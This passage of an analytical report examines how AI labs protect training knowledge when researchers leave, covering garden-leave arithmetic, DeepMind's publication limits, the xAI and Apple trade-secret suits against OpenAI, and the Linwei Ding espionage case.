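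Separate evidence supports the second half of Gilson's argument, that mobility spreads ideas. In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999), Almeida and Kogut traced citations to important semiconductor patents and found that engineers who changed firms carried knowledge around their region, most clearly in Silicon Valley. The study doesn't show how much of the spread is due to California's law, since people in the same area also meet, read each other's papers and share suppliers.

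### What a year's wait protects

DeepMind's waits are more important as delays than as deterrents, so their value depends on how quickly training knowledge goes out of date. Nobody has measured this, and the half-lives used here are assumptions. Suppose a recipe is worth V to a rival on the day a researcher resigns, and loses half its remaining value every h months. After a wait of w months it is worth

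V × 2^(−w/h),

and the wait has protected the rest, a share of 1 − 2^(−w/h).

If a recipe's value has a half-life of six months, one worth $100 million falls to $50 million after six months and $25 million after a year, so a one-year wait protects three-quarters of the value. The table gives the protected share for other assumptions.

| Assumed half-life | 3-month wait | 6-month wait | 12-month wait |
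|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 6 months | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| 12 months | 16% | 29% | 50% |
| 24 months | 8% | 16% | 29% |

Six months is a sensible middle value because it matches Amodei's estimate of how fast costs fall. But that estimate covers the whole field, and a single secret may lose its value in a day, when a rival discovers or publishes the same trick. The formula still holds on average if rivals are equally likely to find the secret in any month. A six-month half-life then means a 75% chance that they find it within a year.

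Facts such as a release date probably go out of date even faster than assumed in the first row, while tacit knowledge may last longer than assumed in the fourth. A year at home under a noncompete would make most of Jumper's news about Gemini worthless, but he would keep most of his skill, which is presumably why Anthropic hired him.

If British reform applied a three-month cap to garden leave as well as noncompetes, the table shows that a lab's protection at a six-month half-life would fall from 75% to 29%. A six-month cap would still keep two-thirds of the protection of a full year, because the last months of a long wait add the least.

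All this assumes that nobody else takes the same recipe to a rival in the meantime, and Google cannot make its Californian staff wait. Suppose five people in California know what a London researcher on garden leave knows. Each has about a 12% chance of leaving within a year, based on SignalFire's figures, and 60% of leavers go to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, according to Zeki's. The chance that at least one of them joins one of those rivals within the year is about 31%. With twenty such people it is 77%. These estimates are rough because they treat the decisions as independent and apply company-wide rates to a small group, but they suggest that garden leave in London protects a secret well only if very few people in California know it.

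That is becoming less likely. Kavukcuoglu, who runs Gemini, moved from London to Mountain View in 2025, and DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving with him (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026). Google disputes this and says much of DeepMind's leadership will stay in London.

### Publication limits and whether they drive people away

A lab can also lose its methods by publishing them, and DeepMind has made publishing harder. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the lab had begun vetting papers more strictly (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months,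 and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. One researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind publishing the transformer papers under the new rules.

Some of the limits on publishing had more to do with reputation than with secrets. DeepMind reportedly held back work that made its own models look weak and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community.

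On the same assumed half-life, a paper's contents lose half their value during a six-month embargo, before competitors read them. Once DeepMind publishes a method, keeping its inventor on garden leave for another six months protects only what the paper left out.

Zeki's Tom Hurd told Nolan that DeepMind's position in the job market worsened around the time it tightened its publication rules. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. Publishing gives researchers a reputation they can take anywhere. Without it, they have less reason to accept less money from DeepMind than a rival would give them. A former engineer said that most people who joined before ChatGPT had joined a research lab, and that Google then asked them to build products.

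The timing is weak evidence because other possible causes arose around the same time. Meta began its hiring campaign two months after the report on publication, Google fell behind in coding, and staff saw a chance to own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies went public. Current DeepMind engineers also complained of exhaustion, and one described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Google gave some staff large retention and equity bonuses, but they told Nolan that the bonuses had not solved the problem.

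Where people went also weakens the argument that they left DeepMind to publish. Most joined Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which also keep their best training methods secret. Someone who left mainly to publish would have been more likely to choose a university. The argument fits the founders of research companies better. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game-playing system AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Hurd said that DeepMind's more research-minded staff were increasingly setting up their own companies. But founders may also want control or a larger share of the profits, and investors who have paid for an AI company's research may not want it to publish its best ideas either.

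## Source code and know-how in court: xAI v. OpenAI

A California lab cannot make its engineers wait before joining a rival, so it relies mostly on trade-secret law to protect what they know. A trade secret is information that is valuable because outsiders don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. In 2025 Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued over staff who had left for OpenAI. It won an early order against one engineer, Xuechen Li, within a week. Its separate case against OpenAI failed before xAI could demand any evidence, so nobody has established whether OpenAI received any of xAI's trade secrets.

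### The files Li copied

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he helped develop and train Grok and had access to components across all of the company's technology. Most engineers at larger labs have narrower access and could take less with them if they left.

xAI paid Li partly in stock. It helped him sell $4.7 million of it in June 2025 and another $2.2 million in July, the second time because it wanted to keep him. The sales may have had the opposite effect, since they left him with less unsold stock to stay for. The money from the second sale arrived on 25 July. On the same day, xAI alleges, Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage, renaming and compressing them first, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned on 28 July. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate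 stating that he had returned all of xAI's documents.

xAI discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from its security software. That was 17 days after the copying and ten days after Li had left. xAI says that Li then met its lawyers twice, with his own criminal defence lawyer present, admitted taking the files and covering his tracks, and gave them a handwritten statement. He also let xAI hold two laptops and a phone. But the passwords he supplied did not include the one for the account that mattered most. He had changed it on the day xAI confronted him, and his lawyer said he did not remember it. xAI therefore couldn't check whether the files had gone any further.

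This account of the admission comes from xAI. Li has denied wrongdoing, according to Stempel (2026) in *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Both could be true, since Li could admit to copying files and still deny that it was illegal.

xAI claimed that the files could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of engineering. That is hard to believe of OpenAI, which already had its own code for training large models. xAI's entire path from entering the market to Grok 4 took less than two years, so the claim makes more sense for a newcomer starting from nothing. Even a newcomer would still need the chips and people who knew how to run them.

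### What xAI alleged against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI on 24 September 2025. It said OpenAI had hired at least eight of its employees in a "hiring spree" to get at its secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025). Besides Li, it accused Jimmy Fraiture, another engineer, of copying source code. The other six were a senior finance executive, whom xAI did not name, and Uday Ruddarraju, Sreekanth Pothanis, Mike Dalton, Hieu Pham and Ethan Knight. Knight appears to be the researcher who left Meta's TBD Lab in the summer of 2025 after less than a month.

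In its formal answer, OpenAI (2025) admitted some of the facts and denied any part in a theft.

| xAI's allegation | Response |
|---|---|
| Li copied confidential files on 25 July 2025 and hid the traces | xAI says Li admitted it in writing; Li denies wrongdoing |
| Li had accepted OpenAI's offer before he resigned on 28 July | OpenAI admits sending the offer on 28 July and says Li accepted by 1 August |
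| An OpenAI recruiter sent Li a link to cloud storage the day before the copying | OpenAI says the link led to documents about pay and benefits, and that Li could not upload anything |
| Li revealed secrets in an interview presentation on 13 July | OpenAI denies that the presentation took place |
| Fraiture copied source code to a personal device | OpenAI says it doesn't know, and that he gave it nothing |
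| The finance executive left as part of a corrupt bargain with OpenAI | OpenAI admits the hire, but says the two had no contact until weeks after he left xAI |
| The other five hires were part of a scheme | OpenAI admits hiring them and denies the scheme |

If OpenAI's dates are right, Li copied the files three days before he had a formal offer, though he had been talking to its recruiter for weeks. The timing may hint at his motive, but it doesn't show whether he copied the files to impress a new employer or to keep a record of his own work.

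The recruiter, Tifa Chen, had also been in touch with Fraiture and used the encrypted messaging app Signal with both men, which xAI presented as suspicious. OpenAI reproduced Chen's emails to Li in its answer, and they support its description of the link as ordinary recruitment paperwork. Fraiture accepted OpenAI's offer by 30 July and started work on 2 September. xAI alleged in its complaint that he had deleted the code while still on garden leave, so OpenAI argued in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that he could not have used the files in his new job. He may still have remembered some of the code, but xAI was suing over the files.

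The finance executive's case is the least clear. OpenAI said he left xAI after three months because he refused to tolerate unlawful activity there. He has made that claim in a private arbitration, but nobody has proved it. OpenAI also pointed out that xAI had recruited its own founders from competitors. Igor Babuschkin, for example, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI could not have started with those founders if it were illegal to hire people with access to a rival's secrets.

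xAI amended its complaint in October 2025 to specify what it regarded as secret. The law firm Beck Reed Riden summarised the list in one of a series of posts on the case, published with Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. It included Grok's source code and architecture, the methods for training and fine-tuning it, the design of the computing clusters that run it, ways of wiring and cooling data centres, and plans for future research. The list therefore covered artefacts, the training recipe and facts about future work. It could hardly have covered tacit knowledge, because a company has to describe a secret before a court can protect it.

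### The order against Li

The FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued him, according to Li's court filings. Agents took three phones, several computers and a flash drive, and told him that he was the subject of a criminal investigation. The investigation has affected the civil case ever since, although being the subject of one is not the same as being charged.

On 2 September 2025, five days after xAI sued, the court granted it a temporary restraining order, finding that xAI was likely to win its trade-secret claim against Li. The order required Li to hand over devices and accounts, and barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that its confidential information had been deleted. OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

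Li then refused to answer many of xAI's questions, citing his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself. A week after the restraining order, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that he had to attend questioning but could refuse to answer individual questions. She also let xAI seek evidence from third parties immediately. In June 2026 Stempel reported that xAI was still suing Li separately, and the press has reported no outcome since.

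The restraining order protected xAI's files but damaged its case against OpenAI. A company can be liable for what employees do in the course of their work, but Li never became an OpenAI employee. As Beck Reed Riden points out, xAI had kept him from working there, so it could not argue that OpenAI had put him to work on stolen code. A lab that discovers a theft this early has to choose between stopping the leak and waiting for evidence against its rival. Stopping the leak is almost certainly better, since the secret is worth more than the lawsuit.

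### Two dismissals and an appeal

OpenAI asked Judge Lin to dismiss the case. To rule on such a request, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they support a plausible claim. If the claim survives, the case moves to discovery, where each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath.

Before the hearing on 3 February 2026, Lin told the parties that she was inclined to dismiss the claims in full (Law360, *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit*, 2026). At the hearing, xAI's lawyers argued that the "whole gestalt" of their allegations was enough (Atkins, *XAI Fights Uphill To Keep Alive OpenAI IP Theft Suit*, 2026). They meant that eight departures, two alleged thefts and one recruiter together looked like a plan, even if none proved much alone.

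Lin dismissed the complaint on 24 February. According to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026), she accepted that xAI might have a claim against a couple of its former employees, but xAI had not sued them in this case. It had also alleged nothing to show that OpenAI encouraged the copying or that anyone used stolen secrets after starting work there. She gave xAI until 17 March to amend the complaint. She refused xAI's request for six months to investigate, saying it should have done so before suing (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

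xAI's new complaint concentrated on the presentation that Li had allegedly given while OpenAI was recruiting him. It said OpenAI wanted to know about Grok 4, released that July, because OpenAI was behind in the reinforcement learning and post-training techniques that Li understood. These are the methods Meta was paying OpenAI's own researchers enormous sums to bring with them that summer. OpenAI may still have been behind xAI in some technique, but it was not short of people who understood the subject.

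Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June 2026. She wrote that asking candidates about their previous work was "a routine part of the hiring process" (quoted in MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI*, 2026) and did not imply that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything secret. If it did, she added, employers could be liable whenever they asked about a candidate's past work.

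xAI gave notice of an appeal on 13 July. Hours later OpenAI asked the judge to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. To win that, OpenAI has to show bad faith, which most courts take to mean both a claim with no reasonable basis and an improper motive. Such awards are rare, and the press has not reported a decision on this one. xAI filed its opening brief with the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 24 August. No ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

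### What the new employer has to have done

The main federal trade secret law is the Defend Trade Secrets Act. A company suing under it must show that it owned a trade secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the defendant misappropriated it. Misappropriation means disclosing or using the secret without consent, or acquiring it by improper means such as theft or breach of a duty of secrecy. If the company sues a former employee's new employer, it must show that the new employer itself misappropriated the secret, induced someone else to, or is responsible for an employee who did so on the job.

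xAI's facts stopped short of this. Li allegedly moved the code to his own account, and Fraiture to his own device. Both did so while xAI still employed them, so OpenAI was not yet responsible for their conduct. Two people copying files while talking to the same recruiter is consistent with encouragement from OpenAI, but it is just as consistent with two people deciding separately to take their work with them. Beck Reed Riden suggests what might have been enough, such as a recruiter's instruction to bring confidential material or a job offer that depended on it.

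xAI also could not argue that Li and Fraiture would inevitably use its secrets in similar jobs. California's courts rejected this doctrine of inevitable disclosure in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), because it would turn an ordinary employment contract into a noncompete. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), a California court added that possessing a trade secret without using it is not misappropriation. An engineer who remembers xAI's entire recipe can therefore join OpenAI without either of them breaking the law, as long as they don't use the secrets.

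The June ruling goes further towards protecting the new employer. According to The Next Web, Lin found that xAI had alleged at most that OpenAI passively received information, which does not count as misappropriation. Suppose an interviewer asks a candidate about his proudest achievement, and he describes one of the $100 million secrets that Dario Amodei says fit into a few lines of code. The candidate has probably broken his contract, but the interviewer has only asked a normal question. The new employer could still be liable if it knowingly used the secret afterwards, but the old employer would have to find out and prove it.

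Labs can also protect themselves with written agreements. OpenAI requires new employees to agree not to bring or use confidential information from earlier jobs. This probably discourages people from copying files, and it gives OpenAI evidence of good faith if they do. But it cannot stop anyone from remembering what worked.

### Whether the bar is too high

In its appeal, xAI argues that Lin set an "impossibly high bar" and gave bad actors a "roadmap" for avoiding liability, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). The argument has some merit. If a recruiter asked for stolen code, the request would be in private messages or an unrecorded conversation. The only people who knew about it would have good reason to keep quiet, and one of them could invoke the Fifth Amendment. xAI's lawyers told Lin that they could not get such evidence before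 discovery, but the case could not reach discovery without it.

But xAI was better placed than most companies in this position. It had held Li's laptops and phone, had examined what it could reach on them, and had been free to seek evidence from third parties in the Li case since September 2025, six months before the final version of its complaint. It still could not cite a message in which OpenAI asked for anything improper. The missing password and Li's silence may partly explain this, but the absence of evidence is more informative than it would be if xAI had never examined Li's devices.

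A lower bar would also have drawbacks. Every large lab regularly loses training staff, and most of those who leave for a rival will have talked to a recruiter first. If a cluster of departures were enough to start discovery, every frontier lab could demand to see its competitors' training records several times a year. Courts can restrict such records to lawyers and outside experts, but those experts would then know how two rivals train their models. Companies could also use the threat of a lawsuit to frighten staff out of leaving, as OpenAI says xAI was doing.

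The Ninth Circuit could agree with xAI without going that far. It might hold, for instance, that proof that a new hire stole files while in contact with the new employer justifies a limited search for those files. Such a search would have helped xAI find copied code, but not an idea that someone had remembered.

### Proving that a model contains a stolen idea

If the case had continued, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used its secrets. In most industries, the owner of a secret can look for signs of use from outside, and Beck Reed Riden gives several examples. A rival that has taken a customer list starts calling the customers. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD*, a competitor's software allegedly contained the same oddities and bugs as the original, which suggested copying because two teams are unlikely to make the same mistakes. In another case, the clue was a series of patent applications in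 the same technical area as the alleged secrets.

A language model offers few such clues, because its maker usually keeps the training code private and releases new capabilities every few months. The firm argues that the problem is more basic, since even the makers cannot fully explain how their models work. It quotes both Sam Altman and Amodei admitting this.

That argument is only partly right. Nobody can trace a model's answer back to a line of training code, but a court would not need to. A lab keeps records of the code it ran, the settings it chose and the dates, and its engineers discuss their decisions in writing. If xAI's code were in OpenAI's systems, an expert with access to them could find it without understanding the model. The main obstacle is getting that access. The lack of understanding of how models work would matter more in setting damages, because the court would have to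 decide how much of a model's improvement came from the stolen method and how much from other changes in the same run.

A remembered recipe is harder to find, even with full access. An engineer who recalls a useful change to the reward method can write new code for it. The records will show an employee proposing an idea, testing it and getting a good result, just as they would if the idea were original. Knowledge of failures leaves even less evidence. If a new hire says that an approach failed at scale, the team skips the experiment, leaving no code, result or document for an expert to examine.

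*WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a case about self-driving cars, is the best precedent for proving use of copied code without access to the defendant's code. WeRide's former chief executive and its former head of hardware allegedly copied its source code and set up a competitor, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left WeRide, AllRide publicly demonstrated advanced driving abilities. WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. AllRide also put its radar at the front of the roof, as WeRide did but most competitors did not. The expert said WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar there. The court ordered a preliminary injunction, a ban that applies until trial, without a direct comparison of the two companies' code.

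The reasoning worked because AllRide was too new to have done years of its own research, but OpenAI was an established lab that improved its models constantly. If costs fall by a factor of four a year, as Amodei estimates, the cost of a given level of performance falls by about 23% in ten weeks (1 − 4^(−10/52)). A stolen technique that cut costs by a fifth would look from outside like ten weeks of ordinary progress.

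Even an unusually large jump would be hard to call impossible. Meta may owe its first reasoning model to its recruits, but other labs had built such models without them. The WeRide argument would be strongest against a start-up that matched its founders' old employer within weeks of their leaving. Anthropic, by contrast, took 26 months to release its first public model.

### Apple's case against OpenAI

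Apple sued OpenAI in the same federal district on 10 July 2026, less than a month after xAI's final defeat. The dispute is about hardware, because OpenAI is developing consumer devices. Apple alleges that OpenAI itself took part in the theft, an allegation xAI failed to make convincingly.

Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. Tan spent 24 years at Apple and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. According to The Next Web, Apple claims he told Apple staff interviewing at OpenAI to bring designs and prototypes to "show and tell" sessions. Liu, an electrical engineer, allegedly kept an Apple laptop after moving to OpenAI and used it to download confidential documents. Apple also accuses the two of coaching new hires to avoid scrutiny when they left Apple, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit*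 (2026). In August, Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information (Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*).

If these allegations are true, Apple has the kind of evidence that xAI lacked. Liu was already working for OpenAI when he allegedly downloaded the documents, whereas Li never started there. An executive who asks candidates to bring prototypes goes well beyond asking about their past work, and a company is generally liable for what its executives do in their jobs. Physical designs are also easier to compare than training methods, because Apple's engineers can take apart a device once OpenAI sells it.

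OpenAI denies the claims and in August asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that Apple had neither identified a legally protected secret nor plausibly alleged misappropriation (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026)). The press has not reported a ruling. On 13 October, Judge Edward Davila gave Apple some of the early discovery it wanted, including a limited set of records and the questioning of three people under oath. Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports that he called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken", but he did not decide whether its allegations were true.

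OpenAI countersued on 27 November, alleging that Apple learned about a new device and future hardware plans by rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). It also says 400 people have left Apple for OpenAI and that Apple is trying to scare others out of following them. Apple denies the counterclaims and says a court has ordered OpenAI to stop using its confidential information, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). Both suits were unresolved at the end of November. OpenAI now has to show that Apple acquired or used its secrets, the same test it persuaded Judge Lin to apply strictly to xAI.

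### Which training knowledge the law protects

Artefacts have the best protection. Copying leaves logs, a court can order a person to return or delete a file, and copying a trade secret can be a crime. Li lost his new job and came under criminal investigation within about five weeks of the alleged copying. But the protection works mainly against the individual, and only after somebody notices. Li could have sent the files anywhere in the 17 days before that happened.

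The Defend Trade Secrets Act also covers the recipe, since it applies to all forms of technical information, but the protection in practice depends on how an engineer takes the recipe with him. If he takes it as a document, the lab can treat it like any other file. If he remembers it, the lab has to prove that a rival used it, usually without seeing the rival's records, and judges applying California law cannot presume that he will use it. Most departures are of the second kind. By OpenAI's reading of the complaint, xAI accused five of the eight people it listed only of changing jobs.

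Facts about a training run can also be protected, and xAI included its research plans on its list of trade secrets. But spoken disclosures leave no trace, and a lab may never learn why a rival brought forward a launch. Tacit knowledge has almost no protection, because a lab cannot separate an engineer's judgment from the engineer. A lab can legally keep that knowledge from a rival only by paying the engineer to stay or, in London, paying them not to work.

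The courts are also slow compared with how quickly this knowledge loses value. In early December 2026, more than 16 months after Li's alleged copying, xAI's appeal was still undecided. If a training recipe has a six-month half-life, as assumed earlier, about 15% of its value would be left by then. xAI could still win damages, but most of what it wanted to keep secret would be obsolete or known to its competitors.

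## Moves to other countries: Linwei Ding, returning researchers and travel limits

A judge in San Francisco could order Xuechen Li to hand over his devices because he was still within the court's jurisdiction. An American employer can do much less about an engineer who has moved to Beijing, so governments sometimes step in. The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied thousands of pages about the company's AI data centres while starting a business in China. His case is unusual, since researchers who leave American labs for Chinese ones are rarely accused of taking files, and far more Chinese researchers stay in the United States than go home.

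### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps GPUs, the chips most companies use to train AI models, run efficiently in its data centres. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the material he took into seven categories. Three concern the TPU, an AI chip that Google designs itself, two concern Google's GPU machines and their software, and two concern a network card that moves data quickly between machines. Together, these materials describe how Google makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

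All of this training knowledge is in artefacts, mostly design documents. None of the seven categories covers a model's weights, its training data or the recipe for Gemini, so someone with the whole collection would learn very little about how Google trains its models, though they would know a lot about the machines it uses.

Ding uploaded files from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He pasted text and screenshots from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and sent them to a personal Google Drive account. According to The Wire China, a member of Google's security team testified that pasting removed the authors' names and folder details that Google's monitoring software used to recognise sensitive material. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents,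 or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors said 105 of them contained trade secrets.

Prosecutors and Ding's lawyers disagreed about how secret those 105 documents were. According to the indictment, Google restricted them to employees who needed them for their jobs. Ding's lawyers replied that more than 160,000 employees could open many of them, that some had no confidentiality notice and that Google had already disclosed some of the information in patents (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, 2026). The jury sided with the prosecution. But if the lawyers were right about access, Google protected its data-centre designs much less carefully than OpenAI protected its o1 model.

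### How Google found out

Ding had been in touch with a recruiter in China since August 2020. In May 2022, the month of his first uploads, he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up. In June the company offered him the job of chief technology officer. He spent the following winter in China helping Rongshu raise money while still employed by Google. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to sell software for running very large clusters of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor, took a 7% stake in Zhisuan.

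Google nearly caught Ding on 2 December 2023, when its security staff noticed him uploading more files from China. An investigator questioned him by video six days later. Ding said he had uploaded the files to keep a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. Ding hadn't mentioned the more than a thousand files he had uploaded earlier. Li signed a similar certificate on his last day at xAI, which also proved unreliable.

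At the end of December, someone outside Google told it that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as the startup's chief executive. Google searched his older activity only after that, and found the uploads 19 months after the first one. xAI noticed Li's copying in its logs after 17 days.

Google had the same kind of logs and other clues. While Ding was in China, an intern scanned his badge at the office for him, so his badge and laptop appeared to be on different continents. Google's system for flagging this kind of mismatch didn't catch him. The volume of data partly explains the failure, since Google's software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

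### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026) called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

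On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The problem was that the theft prosecutors described to the jury ended in April 2023, while their evidence that Ding hoped to work with Chinese state bodies dated from that autumn. Chhabria wrote that by then Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He saw no sign that Ding meant to give the government any secrets. He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

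Ding could have received up to ten years for each count of theft. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year minus a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay almost $190,000 in restitution. Miller puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000.

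The Justice Department is appealing Ding's acquittal on espionage charges, and Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's progress in AI had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

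### Whether anyone used the files

Nobody has shown that the Google files Ding downloaded helped anyone build anything. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent them to another person, though he downloaded them to his own computer shortly before resigning. His lawyers later cited the judge's finding that he never used the documents to build a product, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

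Ding came closest to passing on information in August 2023, when he uploaded a demonstration video while MiraclePlus was considering his application. A MiraclePlus executive watched the video, which prosecutors said showed Ding explaining technology that Google had built. He also told investors that Zhisuan would "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, though that promise doesn't show he could do it.

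Experts at the trial disagreed about how useful the files were. The government's witnesses said the files would let a competitor skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years. A defence expert, Steve Novak, found it "very implausible" that anyone could use them to replicate Google's system or even parts of it. Both could be right if the documents would save time for a large, experienced team but be nearly useless to a small one. Zhisuan had two full-time employees besides Ding. Nobody in Collins's study managed to build even a laser from documents alone.

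Some Chinese companies doubted that Ding's experience would transfer. One told his recruiter that Google built most of its own infrastructure, so its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. Sinovation Ventures, an investment firm, turned down his project because the pitch left too many technical points unexplained. A start-up in China couldn't buy TPUs, and the United States had restricted exports of the Nvidia chips that Ding and Rongshu's chairman planned to use instead.

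In August 2022 the chairman asked Ding to tell colleagues about Google's internal document library, and whether any of it was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were, "but knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job". This is legally wrong, because a trade secret that someone has memorised is still a trade secret, but an employer in California can rarely prove that a former employee took one that way. If Ding had resigned that spring and joined Rongshu without the files, the company would have had the same engineer and he would probably never have been taken to court.

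### Researchers who moved openly

The most senior moves to Chinese companies have been lawful and public. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025, after about 17 years there, to lead AI model research at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025. Both probably brought valuable tacit knowledge and remembered well how their old labs trained models, but nobody has publicly accused either of taking files.

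Both companies have since released stronger models. ByteDance launched Doubao 1.6 in June 2025 and Seed 2.0 in February 2026, and Tencent released a preview of Hy3 in April 2026. These models might have improved without the new arrivals. ByteDance had already released a competitive model, Doubao 1.5 Pro, in January 2025, too early for Wu to have contributed much, and almost every lab's models improved over this period, including those of labs that hired nobody from Google or OpenAI.

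Yao's most influential idea was public before he joined OpenAI. As a doctoral student at Princeton, he helped develop ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, and published it in 2022. If Tencent's agents work this way, its engineers could have learned the method from the paper. To show that Yao brought OpenAI's secrets to Tencent, an outsider would have to find an unpublished OpenAI technique in a Tencent model. xAI could not find its own techniques in a competitor's model, even with a former employee's laptops.

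A leader like Wu or Yao may bring judgment rather than a technique. Someone who has watched Google or OpenAI decide which experiments to fund can help a new employer use its computing power better, and other good researchers may join because of them. Unlike Zhisuan, ByteDance and Tencent are rich enough to make use of that judgment.

Yang Zhilin completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and went back to China to found Moonshot AI in 2023 (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*). Moonshot makes the Kimi models, one of which beat Meta's Muse Spark on most benchmarks in 2026. Yang has therefore probably done more for Chinese AI than anyone who copied files. But he made his name in America through widely cited papers, which researchers in China could read just as easily.

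### How many people return to China

Famous cases give no idea of how often researchers move. Two studies do, and they seem at first to contradict each other.

The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, has studied the people who wrote DeepSeek's main papers. Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* found that only 24% had ever had ties to the United States, and that 63% of those had spent just one year there. A June 2026 update covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations the researchers could establish, 145, or 53.5%, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Depending on how many of the other 85 had worked abroad, the share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41% to 65%.

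DeepSeek's core group is more international. Only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers have spent their entire careers in China. The 80 authors who have had an American affiliation are also the most cited in the pool. Foreign experience may therefore matter more at DeepSeek than the headline figure suggests. But an affiliation can be with a university, and someone who spent a year on an American campus is unlikely to have seen a frontier lab's training recipe.

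The update also reports that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and treats this as a sign that America trains researchers who leave. That inference is weak because the study sampled people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, so it was bound to find that most of them live in China. The sample would not include a Chinese graduate who stayed at Google for the whole period.

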